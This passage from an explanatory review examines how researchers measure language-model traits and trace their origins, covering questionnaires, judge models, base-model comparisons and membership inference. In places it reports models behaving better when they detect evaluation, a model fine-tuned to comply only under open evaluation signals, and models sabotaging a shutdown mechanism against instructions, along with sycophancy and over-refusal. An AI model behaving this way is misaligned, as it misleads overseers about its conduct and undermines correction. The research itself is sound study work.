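answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's level of the trait, and b is a general tendency to pick higher or lower numbers. The sign k is +1 for a statement such as "I worry about things", which indicates neuroticism, and −1 for a reversed statement such as "I keep my cool". If F is the average answer to the first kind of statement and R the average answer to the second, the estimates are:

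θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

On a scale from 1 to 5, an anxious person might give 4 to the first statement and 2 to the second, so θ = 4 and b = 0. A model that answers 4 both times has θ = 3 and b = 1, so it is neither anxious nor calm but tends to choose high numbers. On a test without reversed statements, the person and the model would both score 4 and look equally neurotic.

Meyer and colleagues compared 56 models with 20,993 people. The correlation between agreement with the neurotic statements and agreement with the reversed ones was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models. Under the formula above, b accounts for (1 + correlation)/2 of the variation, which is 9% for people and 84% for models. Across all five traits, the share was 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models.

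The same habit can make a bad test look reliable. Psychologists often measure reliability by how closely the answers to different items match, and a model that tends to choose high numbers will give similar answers to every item. On tests with few or no reversed statements, the models scored between 0.85 and 0.96 on a standard measure of this kind, which would normally count as good to excellent. On balanced tests, the apparent consistency disappeared. Behavioural tasks had the same problem, since a model that tends to choose "option B" appears to prefer risk if B is always the risky option.

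Most of the 56 models were open, and half of those were small. Five models gave the same number to every item in the long test. The ten commercial models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, had about half as much bias as the open ones, but still more than twice as much as the average person. The percentages also describe differences between models, so they can't rule out a trait that all assistants share. But the models mostly scored near the midpoint on every trait, so there is no sign of a strong shared trait.

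Some researchers still defend the questionnaires. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) concludes that models have coherent and relatively stable profiles, but acknowledges that it did not compare those profiles with behaviour. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's response bias is also stable, so stability alone can't settle the disagreement.

### Estimating preferences from choices

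Researchers can make a model choose between two options repeatedly instead of asking it to rate statements. In *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), a model chose between 144 scenarios two at a time, with each of the 10,296 possible pairs presented ten times. If it picked scenario x over scenario y in eight of the ten, the estimated probability of preferring x was 0.8.

The study then turned the choices into a scale of preferences with a method from *Utility Engineering* (2025). Each option has a utility, meaning a number for how much the model favours it. The utility varies a little from one choice to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

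P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose every variance is one half, so the square root equals 1. If the model picks x over y 80% of the time, the two means are 0.84 apart. If it also picks y over z 80% of the time, x and z should be 1.68 apart, and the model should pick x over z about 95% of the time. If it picks x only half the time, the three choices do not fit on one scale, and it would be misleading to speak of a single underlying preference.

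When researchers ask a model to choose between pairs of options, they can check whether its choices are consistent with each other. *Utility Engineering* reports that larger models choose more consistently, with fewer loops in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. But consistent choices in a survey don't show that the model would act on those preferences elsewhere. A forced choice can also produce a preference between two things that the model would never bring up unprompted. And if researchers ask about each pair in only one order, a model that always picks the first option will appear to prefer whatever they list first.

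The coin-flip experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided some of these problems, because nobody asked the model which task it preferred.

### Scoring free text with a judge model

Researchers can observe a trait such as flattery more directly in ordinary replies. They write scenarios, collect several answers to each, and have a second model score the answers against a description of the trait. For example, a user might share a weak business plan and say they have already quit their job to pursue it, and the second model would score how much the reply overpraises the plan. The second model can score thousands of replies cheaply, and people can check a sample of the scores.

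The resulting rate depends a lot on the judge. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for ICML, repeatedly scored the same replies from models with emergent misalignment, changing the judge model and the rules for turning its scores into a verdict. The share of replies judged misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. An investigator therefore can't safely compare rates from two papers that used different judges. Comparing two models under the same judge is more informative.

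A test can be flawed even when judge models agree with people. One benchmark for deception reported 97.1% agreement with human raters, but when Gupta and colleagues examined its scenarios, 18% lacked the facts needed to decide whether an answer was deceptive. Judges can also respond to the wrong features. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compares human and judge ratings of how much each model padded its answers with preambles, disclaimers and offers of help. The judges' ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, against 0.44 for the human ratings, so the judges seem to have relied heavily on length.

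It is often easier to say which of two replies is friendlier than to give each a score for friendliness. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, built a free toolkit on this principle. It takes pairs of replies to the same prompt, usually from different models, and has a judge pick the one that shows more of a trait. It then measures how often the judge picks the model under study:

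strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the judge picks one reply over the other. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how far those picks match the target model's replies beyond chance. Because the replies appear in random order, chance agreement is 50%, so κ = (agreement − 0.5)/0.5. Strength is relevance multiplied by κ. Suppose the judge finds one reply more confident in 600 of 1,000 pairs, and the target model wrote that reply in 420 of them. Relevance is then 0.6, agreement is 70%, κ is 0.4, and strength is 0.24. A negative strength would mean that the target model is less confident than the models it is compared with.

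The toolkit can also compare the judge's picks with the replies people preferred. In 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models, people favoured structured formatting (0.17) and long answers (0.16), and mildly disfavoured concise ones (−0.09). Developers who train on such votes may well encourage these habits, so it makes sense to consider this explanation for a model's long answers before searching its pretraining corpus.

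Because the method compares models, it can miss a trait they all share to the same degree, such as flattering users. Measuring the absolute level of a trait requires a fixed standard, such as how often a model approves a plan that experts consider bad. Results also depend on the exact version of the model. In one of Findeis and colleagues' examples, the GPT-4o in ChatGPT used more bold text and emojis than the standard version for developers.

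### Asking a model about itself

A model's description of itself is also an output, but researchers often treat it as evidence about the model's other behaviour, so it needs its own validation as a separate measure. Human questionnaires may be an unfair test of self-description because they use human concepts. A model may have no useful answer when asked whether it is the life of the party, but it might accurately estimate how often it refuses harmless requests.

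Contreras tested this possibility with 300 questions about the habits of AI assistants, such as excessive caution and unrequested disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every question 30 times. The answers grouped into five traits, all with excellent internal consistency. Contreras also collected 2,500 replies to ordinary prompts and had 151 people rate a sample of them. On average, the models' self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09, while human and judge ratings of the same models correlated at 0.51.

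Self-reports failed most clearly for guardedness, meaning caution and readiness to refuse. People's ratings were more reliable for this trait than for any other, yet the models' self-reports correlated with those ratings at −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded. The correlation for verbosity was higher, at 0.40, but with only 25 models even that figure is uncertain. Borrowed human concepts therefore can't fully explain why self-reports did poorly. Contreras suggests that post-training may shape how a model describes itself without making its behaviour match.

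Validating self-reports with a judge model can make them look more accurate than they are. Self-reports of responsiveness (roughly, how well a model adapts to the user and engages with the request) correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's ratings.

Training can improve a model's self-knowledge, at least on narrow questions. In *Looking Inward* (2024), researchers trained models to predict properties of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The models did this better than other models trained on the same data, and when the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. This is good evidence that the trained models used some information about themselves rather than just guessing what a typical assistant would do.

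These results suggest how to recognise a confabulated report, one that sounds plausible but does not depend on the behaviour it describes. If another model can predict the behaviour just as well from the same information, the report probably adds no information. The report is also no longer a reliable guide to the behaviour if training changes the behaviour but not the report, or if a prompt changes the report but not the behaviour, as with Han and colleagues' agreeable personas.

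A model's explanation of why it has a trait is even less reliable. If an assistant's output attributes its flattery to the people who rated its answers, the explanation may be right, but the assistant could have learned it from articles about chatbots. Without other evidence, an investigator can infer little about the assistant's training from such an explanation.

### Models that recognise a test

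People often present themselves favourably on personality tests, and models seem to do the same. *The Personality Trap* (2026) cites research in which several families of models gave more socially desirable answers to Big Five questions once they could infer that someone was evaluating them. Standard questionnaires are especially easy to recognise because their questions, and advice on answering them, have been online for decades. Meyer and colleagues found less response bias on personality tests than on tests of risk-taking, and suggest this could be because the training data contain more about personality tests.

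Han and colleagues reply that having seen a test does not enable a model to connect its answers to its behaviour. This is a fair defence of their negative result, because familiarity with the questionnaire evidently did not make the answers match the behaviour. The same argument would not defend a study that used such a test to conclude that a model is honest and kind.

Scenario tests can better hide which trait is being tested, but an elaborate story in which a model discovers its boss's secrets may still look artificial. A model that recognises a test would usually behave better, so good behaviour in an obvious test is weak evidence of a good disposition. Bad behaviour can also mislead, if the model treats the scenario as fiction and acts as the villain because the story seems to call for one. Testers can reduce this problem by including ordinary requests like those real users send and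 checking whether the trait appears in both settings. However, an outsider who sees only the final answers cannot be sure what the model inferred about its situation.

### How strong a claim the results support

Gupta and colleagues argue that researchers studying human-like failures, such as deception and self-preservation, often claim more than they have shown. They distinguish three kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence shows how often a model does something in a given setting. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour consistently has harmful effects in realistic use, and causal evidence shows why it happens.

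One study found that models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism despite instructions to allow the shutdown, and presented this as a form of self-preservation. Later researchers found that much of the behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task. The models did interfere with the shutdown, but the evidence did not show that self-preservation was the cause.

Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but peculiar data. After training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned, and after training on crude toilet themes, 4.5% did. Some of the misalignment in other experiments could therefore come from unusual training rather than malicious data. Unusual training alone does not explain the insecure-code results, since the same code had no such effect when the user had asked for it. Still, a misalignment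 rate of a few per cent needs to be compared with the rate after training on harmless but unusual data before anyone looks for a malicious source.

The strongest worry about such standards is that they could delay action on serious risks, as demands for more evidence once delayed the regulation of tobacco. Gupta and colleagues accept that behavioural evidence can be enough to justify monitoring a model or investigating it further. They object only to describing uncertain evidence as if it were settled. Likewise, a well-measured rate of a trait is a good enough reason to start looking for its source. But a questionnaire or judge score alone cannot establish that particular documents caused the trait.

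## What behaviour can show about where a trait came from

As the earlier example of flattery showed, the same behaviour can have several origins. An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence could distinguish it from the alternatives. If two models with different training histories give the same replies to every prompt, nobody can identify the origin of a trait from those replies.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a formal version of this idea for tests of whether a model has good values. Let θ and θ′ be two explanations of a model's behaviour, and D any set of results that a test could produce. The test can't separate the explanations if

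P(D | θ) = P(D | θ′) for every D

Repeating such a test does not help, but a different test might. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small Llama model to comply perfectly when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation. The model behaved differently when prompts signalled an evaluation indirectly, so a tester who used only the open signal could not have distinguished it from a model that always complies. The definition also applies when θ is a claim about origins, such as "the flattery came from pretraining".

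### Goals and reasoning

Even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour leaves its goals open, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove. They were writing about machines that infer what people want from what people do. They split an agent into a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns that reward function into behaviour. The behaviour as a whole is the policy π:

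p(R) = π

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output π. For example, someone who eats chocolate every day may love it and plan well, or hate it and plan terribly.

The natural response is to choose the simplest explanation, but this doesn't solve the problem. Define a reversed planner by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

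(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

An agent that pursues its goals sensibly behaves exactly like one that has the opposite goals and always chooses the actions that serve them worst, and the second description is barely longer than the first. Another very short description is that the agent wants nothing and just follows its policy, π. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than these odd ones. Their arguments for this are informal and less convincing, but the point about opposite goals doesn't depend on the conjecture. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what agents want or how they reason, which observation alone can't supply. People constantly make such assumptions about each other, and often agree on them.

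An assistant that praises a bad business plan may be seeking approval, trying to help but misjudging the plan, or continuing the text as a polite consultant would, with no goal at all. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that observers of animals can usually assume drives such as feeding and fleeing, whereas the drives of language models, if they have any, are in dispute. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues similarly that several quite different motivations would all produce highly rewarded behaviour in reinforcement learning. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that those motivations could still lead to radically different behaviour after deployment.

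The theorem only partly applies here. It concerns what an agent wants, while the origin of a trait depends on the model's history. It also assumes that the observer sees a single agent, but someone studying a language model can often test closely related models, including the same network before post-training. The same comparison isn't possible with a person, because nobody can observe how that person would have turned out without schooling.

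The theorem also describes the worst case, an observer who assumes nothing. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2025) tested how well an observer can infer traits from behaviour after learning from labelled examples. They had a Llama model play characters in a grid world, each with one of four motivations, such as wealth or safety, and one of nine moral outlooks from the game Dungeons & Dragons. Classifiers trained on the characters' actions identified the motivation 98–100% of the time but the moral outlook only 34% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The same action can fit different outlooks, since a character may help a stranger out of kindness or calculation. The exact figures apply only to that Llama model, because the classifiers did worse on characters played by other models.

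### How much one observation is worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to rank explanations that the evidence can't fully separate. Suppose a trait has three possible main origins, pretraining, post-training and a hidden prompt, and an investigator with no reason to favour any of them gives each a probability of one third. The investigator then tests the base model and finds the trait there. Say this would happen with probability 0.8 if the trait came from pretraining, and 0.2 under each alternative, since a base model might show it for unrelated reasons. The equal starting probabilities cancel, so

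P(pretraining | trait in base model) = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 2/3

The probabilities for post-training and the prompt each drop to one sixth. If the base model had lacked the trait, the probability for pretraining would have dropped to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 + 0.8), or one ninth.

An observation that is equally likely under all three origins doesn't help tell them apart. If the finished assistant would flatter a given user with probability 0.9 wherever the habit came from, another flattering reply multiplies all three probabilities by 0.9 and leaves their ratios unchanged. A thousand more transcripts would make it more certain that the assistant flatters users, without showing where the habit came from.

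The answer is only as reliable as the assumed probabilities. If most base models flatter people to some extent anyway, 0.6 may be a more realistic probability than 0.2 of finding flattery in the base model under each of the two alternatives. In that case, finding it raises the probability that the trait came from pretraining to only 40%.

### Comparing related models

The most obvious test is to compare an assistant with its base model, but outsiders need access to the base model and a fair way to question it. A base model may not respond to a survey question by answering it, so Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, taught their base models to reply with an option number before scoring their opinions.

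A model's behaviour and its internal components can point to different origins for the same trait, as two recent papers on sycophancy show. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found that most base models rarely gave in to misleading cues, which suggests that sycophancy comes largely from post-training. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that the internal components that carry a user's stated opinion into the answer already existed in the base model, and that post-training more than doubled the effect of the strongest ones. Both results could be right, because pretraining may build a mechanism that is too weak to affect most answers until post-training strengthens it. In that case, an investigator who saw only the outputs would attribute the habit to post-training and miss the contribution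 of pretraining.

Comparing several assistants built on the same base can correct this kind of mistake. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two open models, OLMo and T5, each on its own instruction data and, separately, on the other's, with three random seeds per combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, including anchoring, where a mention of 74% in the question pulls the answer towards that number. The models' bias profiles clustered more by base model than by instruction data, although even the base-model clusters were loose. On a measure where 1 means perfectly separate clusters, grouping by base scored 0.104, grouping by data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. Assistants that other developers had built on Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

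In one case, comparing fine-tuned models only with their base models would have misleadingly suggested that the instruction data alone explained their belief bias, a tendency to let prior beliefs affect whether an argument seems logically valid. On one test of this bias, the OLMo and T5 base models both scored close to zero, but after their original fine-tuning OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data, most models kept the direction associated with their base, so pretraining had apparently determined how each model would respond to fine-tuning. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so the pretraining corpus may not explain all of the difference.

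Opinions seem easier to change after pretraining than cognitive biases. Liu and colleagues trained models on survey answers from two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, and varied each group's share from 0 to 100%. The models' answers followed the mixture, and exaggerated it on questions covered in training. An investigator therefore can't assume that findings about a cognitive bias such as anchoring also apply to political opinions.

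The same experiments included models that reached a similar political balance through different training. Liu and colleagues told these models to disregard earlier instructions and give the answer typical of the side they favoured less. Among models with two stages of training, those that had been balanced throughout switched 58% of the time. Models that had first learned Republican answers and then moved back to the middle switched only 7% of the time, and those that had started with Democratic answers switched 5% of the time. This test partly revealed differences in training that the balance score did not show, but to interpret such a test, an outsider would need comparison models whose training is known.

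Assistants can also share a trait because one learned from another. When Liu and colleagues trained small models on a larger model's answers to mathematics, general knowledge and common-sense questions, the small models picked up some of its political and religious leanings. This happened even when the small and large models came from different families, although the effect was weakest in a Qwen model. The earlier experiments with lists of numbers had generally found no transfer between unrelated models. Two companies' assistants might resemble each other because both trained on a third assistant's answers, even if the rest of their training data had little in common.

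Outsiders can more easily obtain successive versions of one assistant. If flattery increases sharply between two versions, whatever stayed the same can't explain the increase by itself. But developers often don't say what stayed the same, and a new version may have a new base model, new graders and a new prompt. A change within a few days is more informative, because it is much more likely to come from a prompt or a small round of post-training than from a new pretraining run. A trait's persistence through many versions is weak evidence for any origin, because developers can reuse grading instructions as easily as documents.

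### Changing the prompt or the language

Many developers offer access to their models without the hidden instructions that their consumer products use. If an assistant stops flattering people when those instructions are absent, they were probably necessary for the flattery. If it continues, they can't be the only cause. This test works only if both services run the same model, and the two versions of GPT-4o that differed in their use of emojis show that they may not. Even if the instructions were necessary, they may only have triggered a habit that the model learned from its training data.

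Researchers can compare a model's answers to the same question in different languages without changing its weights. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. The score was average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, on a scale from −100 to 100. It was negative in every language, including Ukrainian (−70) and Russian (−45). The lower the score in a country's language, the more aid that country tended to give Ukraine relative to the size of its economy (correlation −0.71).

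The training text in each language is a plausible explanation. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collected 118 million articles from state media and found that such outlets supply up to 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. But Chupilkin did not trace any answer to training text, and notes that this would require examining the text and testing what happens when it changes. Some of the pattern may also come from models understanding certain languages poorly. A model that does so may give similar ratings to opposite statements, which moves its score towards zero and makes it look more favourable to Russia. The most Russia-leaning score, −27, was in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic.

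*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics. Each model wrote supporting, opposing and neutral passages on each topic, and the researchers measured where the neutral passages fell between the other two. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation and the choice of model for 12%. The pattern across languages was similar in all the models, so a quirk of one company's post-training is an unlikely cause. However, every model received the same translated prompts, so the wording of the translations may be partly responsible. Wording matters in this experiment, because 88% of all the variation was between prompts on the same topic in the same language. The differences between languages did not match known cultural values more closely than chance would predict.

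In other tests, language matters much less. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put questions from Swiss votes to models in the country's four languages. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, but Mistral did so on 50%. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) treats language as something that affects the measurement, not as proof that a model has absorbed a culture's way of thinking.

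### Matching models to human populations

Another approach is to look for the people whose opinions a model's answers most resemble. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to the answers with the answers of 60 demographic groups. For a question with N ordered answers, the similarity is

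1 − W / (N − 1)

where W is the average distance by which probability has to move along the scale to turn one set of answers into the other. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always gives the next answer has W = 1 and scores 0.67, while a model that always answers "not at all" has W = 3 and scores 0.

Base models were closest to moderate, lower-income and Protestant or Catholic Americans. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were relatively closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people. Between the base model davinci and the later text-davinci-003, similarity to liberals fell from 0.774 to 0.721 and similarity to very conservative people fell from 0.772 to 0.661. The later model was less like both groups, partly because it usually put almost all its probability on a single answer, whereas people within each group disagree. It leaned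 liberal only because its similarity to liberals fell less.

The groups that the later models resembled had something in common with the workers who, according to an OpenAI paper, had rated answers for an earlier model. Santurkar and colleagues explicitly decline to conclude that the raters passed on their opinions, because OpenAI had not made public the data and workers behind its commercial models.

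*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) extended the comparison to 66 countries and newer models, including GPT-5. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was closest to opinion in the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895). Its similarity to opinion in China was 0.817 with questions in English and 0.850 with questions in Chinese. It was also surprisingly close to opinion in Slovakia and Mongolia, which the researchers suggest could reflect regional media or text in related languages.

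A simpler explanation is that people in some countries give fairly typical answers. The average across all countries was even closer to the answers from Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia than DeepSeek-R1's answers were. A model with moderate opinions would therefore give answers somewhat like Mongolia's, wherever those opinions came from. Similarly, *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that models asked to answer as a "typical person" landed among Catholic European countries on a map of cultural values, which is little evidence that Catholic Europeans wrote most of the training data.

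A model can also resemble a group without training on any of its text. A developer might instruct graders to reward tolerance and caution, and the model's answers could then match those of educated liberals even if no educated liberal had written or graded any of them. The strength of a resemblance does not show how much of the group's text there was, since post-training can exaggerate a modest majority. To show that a group's text caused the resemblance, researchers would have to change the amount of that text and see whether the model's answers changed.

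### What outputs alone can settle

In the earlier example, pretraining has a probability of two thirds and the other two origins one sixth each. The investigator now removes the hidden prompt, and the flattery persists. Suppose the probability of this result is 0.9 if the flattery came from either stage of training and 0.1 if it came from the prompt. The probabilities then become 78% for pretraining, 20% for post-training and 2% for the prompt. The prompt is nearly ruled out, but pretraining is still exactly four times as likely as post-training, because the result was equally likely under both.

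Someone who sees only a model's outputs can rule out some origins of a trait and rank the rest. Tracing the trait to particular documents is much harder than tracing it to a stage of training. Business letters, self-help forums and old chatbot transcripts could all teach a model to flatter, and the resulting replies might be indistinguishable. Even ranking the origins depends on querying the right related models, and the base model is not available for many commercial assistants. Membership inference, which tests whether a particular text was in the training data, usually requires the model's token probabilities as well as its outputs.

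## Recovering facts about the corpus from the model

Knowing roughly what the corpus contained makes it easier to trace a trait to particular documents. Even when a developer discloses nothing, the model retains some information about its training text. Some methods use this information to test whether a particular passage or dataset was in the corpus. Others estimate how much of the corpus came from each kind of source, or how often a name appeared in it.

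### Testing for a single passage

In membership inference, a member is a text in the model's training data, and a non-member is any other text. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) described an early version of the technique for classifiers in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They trained a second model to recognise how a classifier's predictions differ between members and non-members, and tested the technique on classifiers built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services.

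For language models, the main signal is likelihood. Training makes the texts in the corpus easier for the model to predict, so a member tends to get a higher probability than a similar text from elsewhere. For a text x of L tokens, the usual measure is the average log-likelihood:

LL(x) = (1/L) × Σ log P(xₜ | all earlier tokens of x)

The simplest test flags every text that scores above some threshold. It works poorly because a cliché or a standard legal clause is easy to predict whether or not the model trained on that copy of it. *Identifying Pre-training Data in LLMs* (Tang, Zhu and Yang, 2025) compares methods, several of which therefore adjust for how predictable the text is in general, for example by checking how far a compression program can shrink it or how well a smaller model predicts it.

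Many commercial services return only text, without the probabilities this calculation needs. An outsider can still estimate them by asking for the next word many times. If the true next word comes up in three replies out of ten, its probability is about 0.3. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) does this for every word of a passage. It counts a sampled word close in meaning to the true one as a partial match, because a small number of samples would miss most of the true words.

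This estimate alone is barely useful. On Pythia-6.9B, a small open model, it scored a random member above a random non-member 59% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. To improve it, Niu and colleagues repeat the estimate with other texts placed before the passage, using seven known non-members in one run and seven known members in another. The final score is

score = (LL_non − LL_mem) / LL₀

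where LL₀ is the estimate without any added text. Non-member texts tend to lower the likelihood of a member more than that of a non-member. Suppose LL₀ and LL_mem are both −2.0 for two passages. If LL_non is −2.6 for one and −2.1 for the other, their scores are 0.30 and 0.05, and the passage with the higher score is more likely to be a member. On Pythia-6.9B, this raised the success rate from 59% to 85%.

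Niu and colleagues also tested three commercial models from 2025. With the threshold set to flag 5% of non-members, the method flagged 22% of members for Claude Haiku 4.5, 37% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 67% for GPT-5 Chat, an average of 42%. The test used only 240 passages of 32 tokens each, yet testing GPT-5 Chat alone took about 240,000 requests and cost $267.

The method also depends on having the right example texts. When the researchers mislabelled six of the fourteen, the success rate on Pythia-6.9B fell to chance. Machine-written substitutes did better, at 75%, which matters because outsiders seldom have verified members. *Automated Detection of Pre-training Text in Black-box LLMs* (Hu, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes a text-only detector that also needs a few known examples, and suggests using famous books as members and writers' unpublished manuscripts as non-members.

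### How much to trust a flagged text

The chance that a flagged text really is a member depends on how common members are among the texts being tested. If that share is p, the average rates for the commercial models give

P(member | flagged) = 0.42p / (0.42p + 0.05(1 − p))

If half the candidates are members, a flagged text is a member about 89% of the time. If only one in a hundred is a member, the figure drops to about 8%, because out of 10,000 candidates the test would flag 42 of the 100 members and 495 of the 9,900 non-members.

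Someone who suspects that a famous book was in the training data starts out close to the first situation. Someone who searches millions of forum posts for those that might have taught a model to flatter is probably in the second, or worse. A negative result is also weak evidence that a text is not a member, because the test misses 58% of members. If half the candidates are members, a text that the test doesn't flag has a 38% chance of being one.

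The error rates are uncertain too. Tang and colleagues explain that researchers often don't know what a model trained on, so they count text from before its release as training data and later text as unseen. A test can then score well by picking up on new events and vocabulary. Niu and colleagues tested the commercial models on passages from an updated version of WikiMIA, a benchmark that Tang and colleagues criticise for this reason. The companies haven't published their corpora, so the updated labels must rest on a similar inference. Niu and colleagues' test may do worse when all the passages come from the same period.

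Tang and colleagues took all their texts from news articles of August 2017, so that members and non-members would not differ in date. They made the non-members by translating articles into French and back, replacing some of the words, or having a model rewrite them. Their detector, which needs access to the weights, records which neurons are active for 100 members and 100 non-members, then checks which group a new text resembles. On one model it scored members above non-members 99.7% of the time, compared with 71.8% for an earlier method. But machine-altered news may be recognisable, so the detector may partly have learned to spot the alterations.

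Membership tests also often flag texts that merely resemble a text in the training data. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, conclude that the tests can identify groups of similar texts that a model has memorised, but not reliably which text in the group it trained on. This would be a serious flaw in a copyright case, but it matters less for tracing the source of a trait, since fifty nearly identical sales emails would presumably all teach a model the same manner.

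### Why a flag is not proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that no such test can prove that a developer used a particular text. Proof would require a low false-positive rate for that text:

FPR = P(test flags x | the developer trained the model without x)

To measure the test's false positive rate, someone would have to train the same model repeatedly without x and count how often the test still flagged x. An outsider knows neither the rest of the corpus nor the exact training procedure, and couldn't afford to retrain a large model even knowing both.

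Testing the existing model on other texts doesn't reliably show how often a particular text would be wrongly identified as training data. Zhang and colleagues imagine a text that half of all models would predict unusually well without having trained on it, while every other unseen text gets an ordinary score. A check on the other texts would suggest a false-positive rate of zero, although the true rate for this text is 50%.

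An author might instead compare a published chapter with unpublished drafts of it. Zhang and colleagues object that publication also changes the rest of the web. Reviewers quote the chapter and fans summarise it, so a model could predict it well from those texts alone. Claims about traits have the same problem. A model could learn a villain's manner from discussions of a novel, in which case removing the novel from the corpus would not remove the manner.

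A sound test is possible if the owner of a text plans ahead. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news site that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. If the model never trained on the article, the real number is no more likely to score highly than any other. The chance that it ranks among the top k of N possible numbers is then at most k/N, so it would rank first out of 1,000 by luck at most once in 1,000 times. Hidden watermarks work on a similar principle. Zhang and colleagues also accept a long word-for-word reproduction as proof, because coincidence is so unlikely. But a text can contribute to a model's character even if it contains no marker and the model cannot recite it.

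### Testing a whole dataset

Many weak signals can add up to a strong one, so some researchers test entire datasets. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM*, describe an earlier method by Maini and colleagues, which combines several membership tests into one score. It then compares the average score of the suspect dataset with that of similar texts that the developer cannot have used. Suppose members score only 0.1 standard deviations higher on average, far too little to classify any single text. With 2,000 texts on each side, the difference in averages would be

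z = 0.1 × √(2,000/2) ≈ 3.2

standard errors, which would happen by luck less than once in a thousand times. However, the method needs token probabilities and a truly comparable set of unused texts. If those texts are unpublished drafts, Zhang and colleagues' objection still applies.

Zhou and colleagues developed a version that needs only text. They first fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a dataset of about 15,000 instructions and answers from the company Databricks. Before this training, 168 of the model's 2,136 answers to classification questions nearly matched those in the dataset. Afterwards, 869 did. For questions that required finding information in a passage, the count rose only from 263 to 290, because there are few ways to word a correct answer. A large number of matches therefore does not by itself show that a model was trained on the dataset.

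Zhou and colleagues estimate how many matches to expect by taking several models that have not trained on the dataset and fine-tuning a copy of each on it. They then check whether the suspect model's answers are closer to those of the originals or the copies. The method was always right when the datasets being compared differed clearly, and missed only a few cases when they were very similar. It became unreliable when a developer had used less than half of the dataset.

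This partly answers Zhang and colleagues, since the original models show how a model behaves without the dataset. But those models differ from the suspect model, so the exact chance of a false accusation remains unknown. The method also suits fine-tuning data better than a pretraining corpus, which is too large for such experiments. It could still help in studying traits, because instruction datasets are a likely source of an assistant's manner. If the test showed that a developer had used a public collection of another assistant's conversations, that assistant would be a plausible source of habits the two assistants share.

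*Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of a dataset a developer used. It treats the scores in a suspect dataset as a mixture of members' and non-members' scores and solves for the proportions. If members average 0.6, non-members 0.2 and the whole dataset 0.3, about a quarter of the dataset consists of members. On one large image generator, the estimates were off by about six percentage points on average. The paper tests the method only on images.

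### Estimating the mix of sources

All these tests require a guess about what the corpus contains. An investigator without one can have a base model write freely and see what kinds of text it produces. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) did this as part of a study of 92 open base models. It collected between 5,000 and 10,000 samples from each model, prompting with only the marker that begins a document. A language model then sorted the samples into web pages, code, books, reference works and academic writing. On 300 real documents, its labels agreed well with a person's.

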